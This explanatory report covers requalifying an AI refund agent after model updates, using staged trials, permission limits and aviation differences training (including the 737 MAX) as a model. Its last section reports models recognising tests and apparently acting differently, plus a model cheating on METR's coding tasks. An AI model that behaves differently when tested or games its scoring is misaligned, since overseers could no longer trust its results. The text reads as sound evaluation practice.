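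Shadow running never shows the consequences of the new version's own actions. It would not expose an agent that repeats its payments, for example, because the new version never makes one. Like replay, it does not show how customers would respond if the new version offered store credit where the old one paid cash. After such a difference, the new version is also reading a conversation it would not have had. People looking for weaknesses in the agent cannot find the new version's, because they are still dealing with the old one.

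A week of shadow running at 200 refunds a day gives 1,400 cases and includes a weekend. If the versions' results differ as often as in the replay example, they will differ in about 77 of those cases. Staff should check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, since both versions can be wrong in the same way. The new version goes back for repair if it drafts a forbidden payment or exceeds the error margin the retailer set for the replay.

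Problems found early in a shadow trial can be enough to justify the trial. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow trial of a monitor that checks a live agent's output. On the first day, one rule raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that legitimately repeats across roughly ten sources. The alarm would have recurred every day, so the developers fixed the rule. The monitor then ran for 26 more days without an alarm, which suggests that the fix worked but is little evidence of whether the monitor would catch a real fault.

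### A small share of live refunds

The retailer next lets the new version handle a small share of customers, chosen at random, while the old version serves the rest. This step, called a canary release, provides the first evidence of how customers respond to the new version and how its actions affect later steps. For agents that change records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests requiring approval, so the refund agent could talk to customers by itself but wait for staff to approve each payment.

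Published canary sizes are often too small for this purpose. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions on 1% to 5% of traffic while monitoring error rates and how often the agent hands a conversation to a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5% to 10% for 24 to 48 hours after a prompt change. At 200 refunds a day, the second approach covers only 10 to 40 cases. Even if all of them go well, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% after 10 cases or 7% after 40. Such a trial would reveal an agent that cannot do the job at all, but not one that occasionally makes an expensive mistake.

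The retailer should instead choose the number of cases first. If the new version handles 10% of its 200 daily refunds, the retailer would need 15 days to collect 300 cases and show a serious failure rate below about 1%. A smaller shop with 20 refunds a day would need 150 days at the same share, so it might give the new version half its refunds and finish in 30 days. Either shop should allow at least two weeks, because customers may take that long to dispute a decision.

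Three hundred cases are still too few to detect a moderate decline. If the old version gets 4% of refunds wrong, the retailer would expect about 12 errors, but anything from 6 to 18 could easily be chance, so an increase to 6% would probably go unnoticed. The replay's paired comparison is better evidence about average accuracy, while the canary is better at finding problems that arise only in live work.

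A canary also needs a written stop condition and a named person with the authority to stop it. For the refund agent, one payment to the wrong account would be enough to send it back. The retailer should log the identity of both versions, the number of cases, any alerts and any steps it took to compensate customers. If it stops the trial, it can find everyone the new version dealt with and correct their refunds.

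### Reduced permissions, then full restoration

Once the canary succeeds, the new version can take over all refunds, with narrower permissions than the old one had. For example, it might issue refunds of up to $50 on its own and need approval for anything larger. Staff check the small refunds afterwards. After 15 days, the retailer has 3,000 cases. If there are no serious failures and reviewers miss nothing, that is enough to show that the serious failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

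The retailer can check that reviewers are still reading closely by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This stage doesn't test the agent's judgement on larger refunds without human review, so the retailer should restore the old limit in steps and keep checking a sample.

| Stage | What the new version may do | Time at 200 refunds a day | What sends it back |
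|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Draft decisions, with no effect | 1 week | A forbidden action in a draft, or too many errors |
| Small share | Handle 10% of customers, with approval for each payment | 15 days | A forbidden proposal, or harm to a customer |
| Reduced permissions | Handle all refunds and pay up to $50 alone | 15 days | A serious failure, or a rising correction rate |
| Full restoration | Pay up to the old limit, with sample checks | Until the next change | The same events, or another model update |

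The first three stages take 37 days. If the retailer starts when it receives Anthropic's minimum 60-day notice, it has 23 days left for replay and repairs. The old version can keep full autonomy on most refunds for the first 22 days of the trial, but the agent then needs extra approvals for the next 15 days.

An agent should lose autonomy faster than it regains it. shyanming recommends that any incident immediately lower the agent's autonomy for that type of action, pending review, while a named person decides every promotion. But an attacker can trigger automatic demotion on purpose, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. For example, a refund agent that lost its permissions whenever a customer pasted in suspicious text would be easy to disable. The retailer could instead block that conversation and demote the agent only if it obeyed the text.

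### The AWS delivery gate

AWS automates part of this process. Its delivery gate installs a changed agent in a staging environment, a copy of the live system without real customers, and tests it on cases with known correct outcomes. These include attempts to give the agent hidden instructions or make it reveal private data. A single unauthorised tool call during any of these attacks blocks the release. If the agent passes, AWS records it as the last known stable version.

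The rule is strict, but an agent's chance of passing depends on how many attacks the suite contains. An agent that falls for 2% of such attacks has a 36% chance of getting through 50 without a mistake.

After release, AWS plants artificial cases in a small share of live traffic. Software checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order and avoids the forbidden ones, but ignores the wording of the replies, which naturally varies. For example, a retailer could plant a complaint about an order too old for a refund and check that the agent never calls the payment tool. If the agent's safety score falls below the minimum, the system cuts the agent's permissions and reinstalls its last stable version.

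The gate runs after every change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions. Model updates are not on that list, although the same post names them as a reason agents become unreliable. A planned switch might still trigger the gate if the model's name is part of the configuration. But when a vendor reroutes requests, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, nothing in the retailer's files changes, so the gate does not run. The retailer should add model updates as a trigger and run the gate on a schedule in case the vendor doesn't announce a change.

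Reinstalling the last stable version also works only while the vendor still serves the old model. After that, the retailer can restore its old prompts and tools, but it would have to run them with a different model, and that combination may be untested. The retailer should then fall back on human approval or another model that has already qualified.

### Reviewing only the authority that a change affects

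The stages above restore autonomy, but they don't determine how much the retailer should withdraw when the model changes. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, published in November 2026, is a detailed design for making that decision. The agent's owner first sets a limit on its authority, and the system then works out how much authority the current evidence supports within that limit.

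The design treats whether evidence is valid and whether it applies as separate questions. After an update, a test report on the old model is still valid if it is genuine and has not expired, but it may no longer apply because the agent no longer uses that model. The retailer can therefore keep its old record as an accurate history without using it to justify the new model's permissions.

The system also records which evidence supports each permission. When something changes, it reassesses only the permissions whose evidence depends on what changed. For example, the refund agent's permission to pay without review is based on the old model's record, so a model update triggers a reassessment. The test of the gateway's $500 limit still counts because it does not depend on the model.

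The retailer's policy then determines which permissions the agent keeps. The retailer might withdraw all authority to pay until there is new evidence, or withdraw only the permissions that the existing evidence no longer supports. If an earlier test explicitly covered the new model too, the retailer might leave all permissions in place.

Whenever authority changes, the system increases a version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch. Each approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved, and a checkpoint rejects actions with an old number. Suppose the agent's old model approves a $400 refund on Friday night and the payment waits in a queue. On Saturday the retailer switches models and lowers the agent's limit to $50. The checkpoint rejects the payment on Monday, and someone has to approve it again under the new limit.

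Shajari tested the design in an open-source trading program with a simulated broker, and all 48 tests based on the trading rules passed. When the model changed, the agent lost some authority, although the paper does not report the exact new limits. When the market entered unfamiliar conditions, the maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent could no longer trade live. The agent regained both permissions once conditions were normal. An unrelated change to a dashboard's colours did not affect the agent's authority. The checkpoint also stopped an outdated order before it reached the broker.

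One test gave the same evidence to two owners with different policies. The cautious policy allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no live trading, while the other allowed $5,000 and kept live trading. The design can apply a retailer's rule consistently, but it cannot determine whether a passed replay justifies a limit of $50 or $500.

These tests show that the software follows its rules in one simulated domain. Shajari fed each change directly into the system, so the tests don't measure how often it would miss one. If a vendor revises a model without notice, or the map leaves out a dependency, the old permissions stay in force. A real payment provider might also accept a payment in the moment between the last check and a change to the limit. The tests cover losing authority and getting it back, but not a gradual rise from a low level. Shajari wrote the framework, the software and the tests, and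 has applied for patents on parts of the approach. Independent trials in other domains would be much stronger evidence.

### Limits that apply to any model

Companies can also respond to model updates by relying less on an agent's track record. The consultancy Cognizant (2026) argues that they should separate the model, which they will keep replacing, from the controls over what it may do. These controls include checks before each important action, access only to what the current task requires, and a way to stop the agent quickly. Cognizant presents no trial of them, and it has a commercial interest in companies building them. Still, its central argument holds for any control that works regardless of what the model does. For example, a gateway that pays refunds only to the original payment card prevents payments to strangers, whichever model is in use.

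With such limits in place, the agent may not have to prove again that it avoids some failures. If the gateway enforces the original-card rule, the retailer does not need thousands of clean refunds to show that the new model won't pay the wrong account. Reversible actions help in a similar way. A 24-hour delay before payment lets staff cancel a mistake, provided that someone checks for mistakes in that time.

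Spending caps reduce the evidence needed for the remaining failures. Suppose each failure costs no more than a cap L, the agent handles v refunds a day, and the retailer will accept an average loss of B dollars a day. Since n clean runs show a failure rate below about 3/n:

clean runs needed = 3 × v × L / B

days needed = 3 × L / B

With a cap of $500 and an acceptable loss of $100 a day, the retailer needs 15 days of clean work. With a cap of $50, it needs a day and a half, although the other reasons for a longer trial still apply. The second formula doesn't include the number of refunds per day because a smaller shop collects evidence more slowly but also has fewer chances to lose money. This helps the retailer with 20 refunds a day, which would otherwise need 150 days to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it can accept the same $100 daily loss, it needs only 15 days. If it can afford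 to lose only $10 a day, it needs 150 days again, or 15 if it lowers the cap to $50.

The cap must apply to each order as well as each payment, or an agent could split a $900 refund into two payments of $450. The formula also assumes that failures are independent and cost only money, so it does not cover an agent that reveals a customer's address.

shyanming combines limits with earned autonomy by letting company policy set a ceiling that no record can raise, while evidence sets the agent's level below it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) formalises a similar idea. An agent can lose authority freely but needs evidence to gain it, and it can never exceed the ceiling. A separate guard can suspend the whole grant if the agent has changed too much since the user approved it. The paper warns that the evidence requirement gives no protection if the agent can produce the evidence itself.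 A refund agent should therefore not earn credit by marking its own cases as resolved.

Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, proposes a ceiling that a good record can help to raise. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, which has not adopted it. The system may recommend a higher ceiling after at least 20 sessions if all five of the agent's behaviour scores are high enough, but a person must approve the increase. Twenty sessions are weak evidence, because even 20 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The scores are also tied to the agent's identity and fade only when the agent is inactive, so a busy agent that keeps its identity after a model update would keep its old model's scores. A fixed ceiling is safer for a retailer that changes models every year.

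With firm limits in place, the record matters mainly for actions within those limits that are too risky for an untested model. If most refunds are under $50, the agent might regain permission to pay those soon after a successful replay and canary. It would need a longer record to pay refunds between $50 and $500, and anything larger would always need a person.

An agent can stay within its limits and still make wrong decisions. Suppose the new version pays 30 invalid claims a day, averaging $30 each. It would cost the retailer $900 a day, or more than $300,000 a year, without breaking the $50 limit or paying a stranger. A daily cap would help little, because it has to be high enough to cover all the valid refunds. A cap also wouldn't catch an agent that wrongly refuses refunds. To find either kind of error, the retailer has to check a sample of ordinary decisions, including refusals, after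 every model update.

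## Aircraft type ratings and differences training as a model

The retailer also has to decide how much to test each kind of update, because a changed setting should need less testing than a new model. Aviation regulators make a similar decision when a manufacturer releases a new version of an aircraft that pilots already fly. They grade the differences from A to E, and the grade determines how much training and checking the pilots need. When the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, its pilots were not trained on MCAS, a new flight control function that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

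### Type ratings and variants

A type rating is a permanent entry on a pilot's licence showing that the pilot has completed the training and tests for one type of aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on these ratings is *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025). US captains need a rating for any large aircraft and any jet. In Europe, EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data (OSD)* (2021) requires one for aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg, seat more than 19 passengers, need two pilots or have a jet engine.

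One type rating can cover many versions of an aircraft. The FAA's B-737 rating applies to every airliner in the family, from the original 737-100 to the 737 MAX. EASA calls an aircraft a variant if it has the same basic design and type rating as another but pilots need some extra training to fly it. Pilots who already know the base aircraft take differences training, a short course on what has changed.

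Under US airline rules, differences training must repeat the full initial course unless the FAA finds that particular subjects or manoeuvres are unnecessary. Someone therefore has to justify leaving material out, much as the retailer's new model must be shown not to be unacceptably worse than the old one.

### How a board compares two aircraft

A Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff makes the comparison. The manufacturer names a base aircraft, lists how the new one differs and proposes a level of training. The board can accept the proposal or set stricter requirements. The board and the manufacturer agree on the tests and how to interpret each possible result before the evaluation begins.

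The test pilots know the base aircraft well and start with no training on the new one. The board applies whichever of these tests the case needs:

| Test | What the pilots do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Take a flight check in the base aircraft, then in the new one without training | A pass allows Level A or B |
| T2 | Fly selected manoeuvres in both, again without training | A pass allows Level B, C or D, and a failure means Level E |
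| T3 | Take the proposed training and a check, then fly realistic trips | A pass confirms Level B, C or D |
| T5 | Take the proposed course for a new type | A pass confirms the Level E training |

T4 and T6 concern how recently pilots must have practised. If a change clearly does not affect how the aircraft flies, the board can decide from documents alone. It did this in 2018 for a 737-800 converted to carry freight, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) on the 737.

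The realistic trips in T3 include ordinary routes, weather and air traffic control. The FAA adds them because a formal check tests a pilot's skills only in a limited, highly structured setting. A small live trial serves the same purpose for a refund agent that has passed its replay.

A failed test generally does not lead to a lower level. If poor training caused a T3 failure, the manufacturer can revise the course and repeat the test with different pilots. Repeated failures can raise the aircraft to Level E, which may require a separate type rating.

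### The five levels and their tables

The FAA and EASA use nearly the same scale:

| Level | What has changed | Training | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Something minor and self-evident | A handout or bulletin | None at the time |
| B | A system or procedure that needs explaining | A lecture, video or computer course | An oral or written test, or a check of one task |
| C | A system or task that pilots must practise | A device that simulates the system | A hands-on check of that system or task |
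| D | Several skills that pilots must combine in real time | A device that simulates flight | A partial proficiency check |
| E | So much that pilots need a full course, sometimes with credit for experience | A high-fidelity simulator or the aircraft itself | A full proficiency check |

One of the FAA's conditions for Level A is that safety must not suffer if a pilot never reads the information or forgets it. A different engine mount that slightly increases vibration would qualify.

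The manufacturer lists the differences in tables. In the FAA's sample tables, guidance bars that start at 12 degrees instead of 8 need Level A training, a new audio system needs Level B, tuning the radios through new units needs Level C, and a speedbrake with variable positions needs Level D. The board grades training and checking separately, so the audio system needs a lesson but no test. EASA asks for three tables, which cover general characteristics, systems and manoeuvres.

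A master table then gives each pair of aircraft a single level, which is the highest level in the detailed tables for that pair. One Level D item therefore makes the whole pair Level D, even if everything else is Level A, so many trivial differences can't average out a serious one.

Each airline also prepares its own tables, because its aircraft may have different equipment and its pilots may know a different base aircraft. It can train its pilots above the level the master table requires, but not below it. In Europe, airlines must follow some of the manufacturer's data, including the master tables between variants, but the course timetable is only a recommendation. The FAA's guidance is not legally binding in itself, but FAA inspectors use the board's reports when they approve an airline's training.

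### From the 737 NG to the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX succeeded the 737 Next Generation (NG). Pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Requiring simulator sessions would have made the new aircraft less attractive to airlines with hundreds of 737 pilots. Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required them.

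In July and August 2016, the FAA's board compared the 737-800, an NG model, with the 737-8, the first MAX. It used the T2 test to compare handling and the T3 test to evaluate the proposed training. The FAA approved Level B differences training, so pilots who already flew the NG could qualify through computer-based training, without a simulator. The FAA certified the 737-8 on 8 March 2017. The aircraft was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's preliminary findings in *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

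The MAX had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. A faulty reading from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow could trigger it. House investigators concluded that Boeing had concealed the software from pilots and withheld crucial information from the FAA and airlines, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Because pilots did not know about MCAS, the training could not prepare them for its failure.

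Boeing learned during development that pilots might not quickly diagnose the malfunction, but it changed neither the design nor the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* gives these death tolls and reports that the MAX was grounded after the second crash. In a report, the House committee's majority staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The FAA's later decision to require pilots to learn about MCAS also supports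 the case for better training.

The board repeated the handling comparison in March 2019 with revised software, and the results agreed with those from 2016, so it had not simply misjudged how the aircraft handled. The two aircraft could feel alike to a pilot even though one had a system that became dangerous when a sensor failed. Similarly, a new model could match the old one's average on refunds and still do something harmful when the order database returns bad data.

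The first draft of the new training requirements after the accidents still did not include simulator work on MCAS, according to AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements*. By October 2020, the FAA had proposed that every pilot should see MCAS activate in a full-flight simulator while recovering from a stall (AIN, 2020). Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU contributed recommendations, according to Airport Technology.

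The final requirements, from November 2020, also cover what MCAS does, how it can fail and which alerts follow. Pilots must practise dealing with a runaway stabiliser, where the tail surface that trims the aircraft moves when it should not, and repeat the exercise at least every 36 months. Another exercise starts with one fault that sets off several alarms at once. Training on unreliable airspeed must include false sensor readings. Because of the accidents, the FAA also requires this airspeed training for pilots of the older NG.

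The MAX kept the same type rating as every other 737, so 737 pilots did not have to retrain from scratch. They did need simulator practice on particular failures, which a well-informed board could have required in 2016.

### What the FAA changed afterwards

The 2025 guidance tells boards to choose a base aircraft that shows the combined effect of changes over the design's lifetime. Otherwise, small changes could add up to a large difference that nobody has tested. A retailer faces the same problem if it compares each new AI model only with the one before.

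Manufacturers should now also tell the board about any system that can control the aircraft without a crew command, and how it can fail. If a safety assessment assumes that pilots will correct a fault in time, the manufacturer should explain why.

The FAA's *Use of Air Carrier Pilots During Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* requires boards evaluating large airliners to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience. A 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*, which adds the 737-10, reflects this requirement. Eight pilots from the United States, Canada and Ireland took part in the evaluation, with between 2,600 and 35,000 flight hours. The FAA has no records of how experienced the pilots in earlier 737 evaluations were, so its records can't show whether the 2016 test pilots resembled the people who would fly the MAX.

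Even under the stricter process, the board found that a handout (Level A training) was enough for the 737-10's landing gear and for a new system that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

### Difference levels for agents

A similar scheme for agents would start with a base version, the model version the agent was using when it earned its current autonomy. The model vendor would publish the differences between that version and the new one. The retailer would add its own table for the harness, because the same model change can affect two agents differently.

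| Level | Kind of change | Test before the agent keeps its autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on decisions, and no harm if nobody reads the notice | Review of the documents |
| B | Same model, with a small change in how the agent connects to it | A few dozen cases, with staff checking the output |
| C | Same model, with a change that could affect one kind of behaviour | A replay aimed at that behaviour |
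| D | A new model from the same family | A replay of the whole job, then live work in stages |
| E | A new model family, or a failure at Level D | Full requalification |

As in aviation, the highest level for any item would apply to the whole update. The retailer would start by assuming Level E and move down only with evidence for a lower level.

**Level A: a longer output limit.** Suppose the vendor doubles the maximum length of a reply. The retailer's logs show that its agent has never used more than a quarter of the old limit. An employee records the change, and the agent keeps its permissions. The next scheduled replay includes the new setting, as pilots may answer questions about a Level A change at their next regular check.

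Kübler and colleagues found that moving the same model to different hardware can change which answers it gets right. For a refund agent, that would be at least a Level C change, even though it looks like a minor engineering change.

A lost setting is an example of a **Level C** change. Suppose the retailer keeps its model but has to move to an API version that rejects its lowered temperature setting. The retailer mainly needs to check whether the agent has become less consistent. It chooses 300 different past refunds and runs each one five times with the old setting and five times with the new one. Before the test, it decides that the five runs may disagree on the amount in no more than 20 cases.

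They disagree in 12 cases with the old setting and 15 with the new one. Across all the runs, the agent never pays an unauthorised refund or produces output in a format that the payment software rejects. It passes and keeps its autonomy without a live trial. At 15 cents each, the 3,000 runs cost $450.

**Level D** covers a new model from the same family. Suppose the retailer moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. It first runs Sol with the old prompts, much as pilots in T2 fly the new aircraft without training. Because of Toloka's findings on repeated calls, the retailer adds cases that could lead to duplicate refunds. If Sol passes the replay, it goes through the 37-day staged trial.

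An aircraft that fails T2 goes to Level E. That would be too harsh for an agent that only needs a clearer instruction about output format. If someone has to rewrite the refund rules in the prompt before the new model can match the old one's results, Level E is more reasonable, because both the model and much of its harness are new.

Nearly every model replacement would be graded Level D or E, so grading saves the least work on the most demanding updates. It is more useful for frequent small changes to the system around a pinned model, and it makes it harder for a manager in a hurry to call a new model a minor update.

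### Where the analogy breaks down

When a pilot changes aircraft, the pilot's record still describes the same person, with the same training and habits, so differences training only has to add what is new. Changing an agent's model replaces the part that made the decisions, and the new model has no old skill that a handout could update.

Unlike an aircraft level, which shows how much a qualified person has to learn, an agent level shows how much testing an unfamiliar decision-maker needs.

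This also limits how much credit can carry over. A pilot who can land one 737 in a crosswind probably has most of the skill needed to land another. A new model may handle partial refunds as well as its predecessor did, but that would be because the two were trained similarly, not because the predecessor had practiced at this retailer.

The statement of differences is also harder to write for a model than for an aircraft. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS, so they knew the MAX had it and could have put it in the tables. A model vendor can list a new price, an output limit or a removed setting, but it can't list which refund requests the new model will decide differently.

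The vendor would have to build much of the table from tests. EASA's third table, which covers manoeuvres, is a better pattern for this than its table of systems. An agent's table could have rows for behaviours, such as how often the agent repeats a call, whether it checks a record after changing it, and whether it acts on a false claim of authority. Each row would give measurements for the base version and the new one. The table could not cover every behaviour, and untested ones should appear as "not evaluated", the label the FAA uses for aircraft comparisons that its board has not validated.

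The FAA has to judge from a few test pilots how thousands of others will cope. Agents have an advantage here because every copy of a pinned model has the same weights, so a careful measurement of one copy applies much more directly to the rest. The harness can still change the result, so the retailer also needs to run its own tests.

### Differences training for supervisors

Startups Magazine's *Why AI agents need to re-earn the license to operate* compares agents to pilots who must pass regular simulator checks. Its main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and unfamiliar warnings and conflicting instruments disoriented the crew. The example supports regular testing, but it fits an agent's supervisors better than the agent. The pilots had to take over when the automation stopped working, as a retailer's staff must when an agent fails.

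When the model changes, supervisors keep the habits they formed with the old one. Bansal and colleagues found that such habits can make a team perform worse with a more accurate model, so supervisors need to know what has changed.

The retailer can set separate levels for the agent's tests and the staff's training. A new model may need Level D testing, while a half-hour briefing is enough for the people who check its work. If the new version fails in ways that are hard to spot, staff should practise on examples.

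The retailer could use the replay for this by mixing ten of the 25 regressions from the earlier example with 30 correct drafts and asking each reviewer to find the errors. If reviewers miss many of them, the retailer should give them more practice or keep the agent's permissions lower. One reviewer's score is only a rough guide, because someone who catches all ten could still be missing up to a quarter of such errors. Combining several reviewers' scores would give a better estimate for the team.

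EASA requires manufacturers to identify "training areas of special emphasis", including knowledge and skills that pilots need to handle serious failures. A similar list for refund staff might include duplicate payments, hidden instructions in customers' messages and decisions that look correct in the agent's explanation but not in the payment record, as in Toloka's travel case.

Going back to an old version can require training too. In 2016 the FAA's board tested the course for moving from the 737-800 to the 737-8, and in 2017 it tested the course for moving back. If the retailer returns to its old model after an incident, some reviewers may have forgotten that model's common errors, and newer staff may never have known them. A one-page summary of those errors would help them on the first day.

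Staff also need to remember how to do the work without the agent. In a 2026 draft, the FAA asks airlines to list manual manoeuvres that pilots should train for to maintain their flying skills. The retailer could have each reviewer decide a few complaints a week without seeing the agent's draft. The reviewers would then still be able to handle the queue if the retailer ever had to switch the agent off.

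### Who sets the level and what vendors must disclose

The strongest part of the aviation model is that the manufacturer proposes a level but does not approve it. Both a model vendor and a retailer's project manager may have reasons to prefer a low level, so someone else should set it. Until an outside body sets levels for agents, the retailer could let an employee whose budget does not depend on the update decide. That person should set the level before seeing the test results and record the reasons.

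The MAX also shows the limits of a separate board. The House committee criticised Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight as well as the company's secrecy. A board that tests only the differences the manufacturer lists can miss whatever the manufacturer leaves out. An independent tester should therefore test an agent on a random sample of ordinary work and on some deliberate failures, such as missing records or contradictory data, even if the vendor reports no relevant change.

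The vendor should have to disclose anything that can change the agent's behaviour without an instruction from the retailer. Examples include Google's rerouting of requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to another model and changes to how long a model thinks before it answers. The vendor knows when it makes these changes, so it can announce them even if it cannot predict every effect.

A duty to disclose known changes would not have prevented OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy and so had no results to disclose. Vendors would also need to publish which behaviours they tested, how they tested them and which they did not test. A retailer could then see that the vendor had not tested for sycophancy and run its own test.

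The retailer should disclose its own assumptions to whoever sets the level. For example, if it relies on a 24-hour payment delay, it should show how often staff catch mistakes in that time, including at weekends and during sales. The FAA asks manufacturers for the same kind of evidence when they assume a pilot will respond in time.

Aviation's pace would be too slow for AI agents. The FAA issued eight numbered revisions of its 737 report between July 2017 and August 2026, while new AI models appear every few weeks. An outside body that took a year over each comparison would often finish after the model had been withdrawn. It could work faster by running a standard set of behaviour tests on every new version and publishing the results within weeks. Each retailer would then test the parts that depend on its own tools and rules.

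## Why a new model can pass requalification and still fail in use

Replays and standard behaviour tests both depend on the assumption that an agent that does well in testing will do about as well at work. If that assumption fails, a retailer could follow the procedure carefully, restore its agent's autonomy and then learn from its customers that the new model is worse. The model may have recognised the test or exploited its scoring. The test may also have contained wrong answers or been used too often.

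### How many companies have seen it happen

In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 people about how their organisations test AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61% of those whose organisations test before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass and then fail customers in the past year. The 61% isn't a failure rate, because a company with one failure in a hundred releases counts the same as one with a failure every month.

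The survey also asked whether organisations allow changes to live systems based on automated test results alone, without human review. Among those that deploy autonomous agents, 56% already did or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 32% that already did allowed it only for certain low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

The fall is weak evidence. About 118 of the August respondents had autonomous agents, so even with a random sample the 56% could be off by 9 points either way. If July's sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 19 points. But the July and August respondents were separate groups of people who chose to take part. August's group included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). That doesn't explain the fall, since the figure for those buyers fell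 even further, from 88% to 61%, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Results also varied widely between the earlier surveys. In June, about two-thirds of respondents allowed or were working towards unreviewed changes, according to a reprint in Machine Learning Times. Between June and July, the share that fully trusted automated testing nearly tripled, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, while about as many companies as before reported failures after a passed test. Such large changes within a month are probably largely due to differences in who answered. The reports of failures are more reliable, because roughly half the respondents or more reported them in all three surveys.

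### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of tests and real conversations. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would pick out the test roughly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial vendor's family, the newest model did best.

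Standard tests are even easier to spot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in every group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

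A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a retailer only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on that is mixed. One study that Kaplan cites found that models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which researchers adjusted several models' internal awareness of being tested, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether it has done so. Kaplan reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

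Suppose, as a hypothetical bad case, that a refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test cases, it will break the rule an average of 0.2 times in 1,000 tests, and it has an 82% chance of not breaking it at all. With 1,000 real customers, it would break the rule about 19 times. Real models are probably less extreme, because GPT-5.2 was directly asked whether it was seeing a test, and an agent processing a refund may never consider that question.

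The best defence is to build the test from real work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures, the rate of evaluation awareness was within 2.6 times the rate in live use. Even at the top of that range, the invented refund agent would judge only 14% of the cases to be tests and would break the rule about 17 times in 1,000, so the retailer would almost certainly notice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that if test tasks match real ones, anything suspicious about them will raise the same suspicion in live use, so the results will still be representative.

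Realistic tests also predicted live behaviour fairly well. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 releases. When the rate of one changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In one case, though, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the test and live environments.

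For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. That supports carrying over part of an old record. But the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed most are the ones a retailer most needs to know about, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of them.

For agents, the simulated tools have to be realistic too. In a test with OpenAI's coding agents, another model compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator could also use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that day, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The result supports using a dated copy of the order database in a refund replay.

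### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also score well without doing the work. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the result depended on how it counted those attempts:

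| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced different figures.

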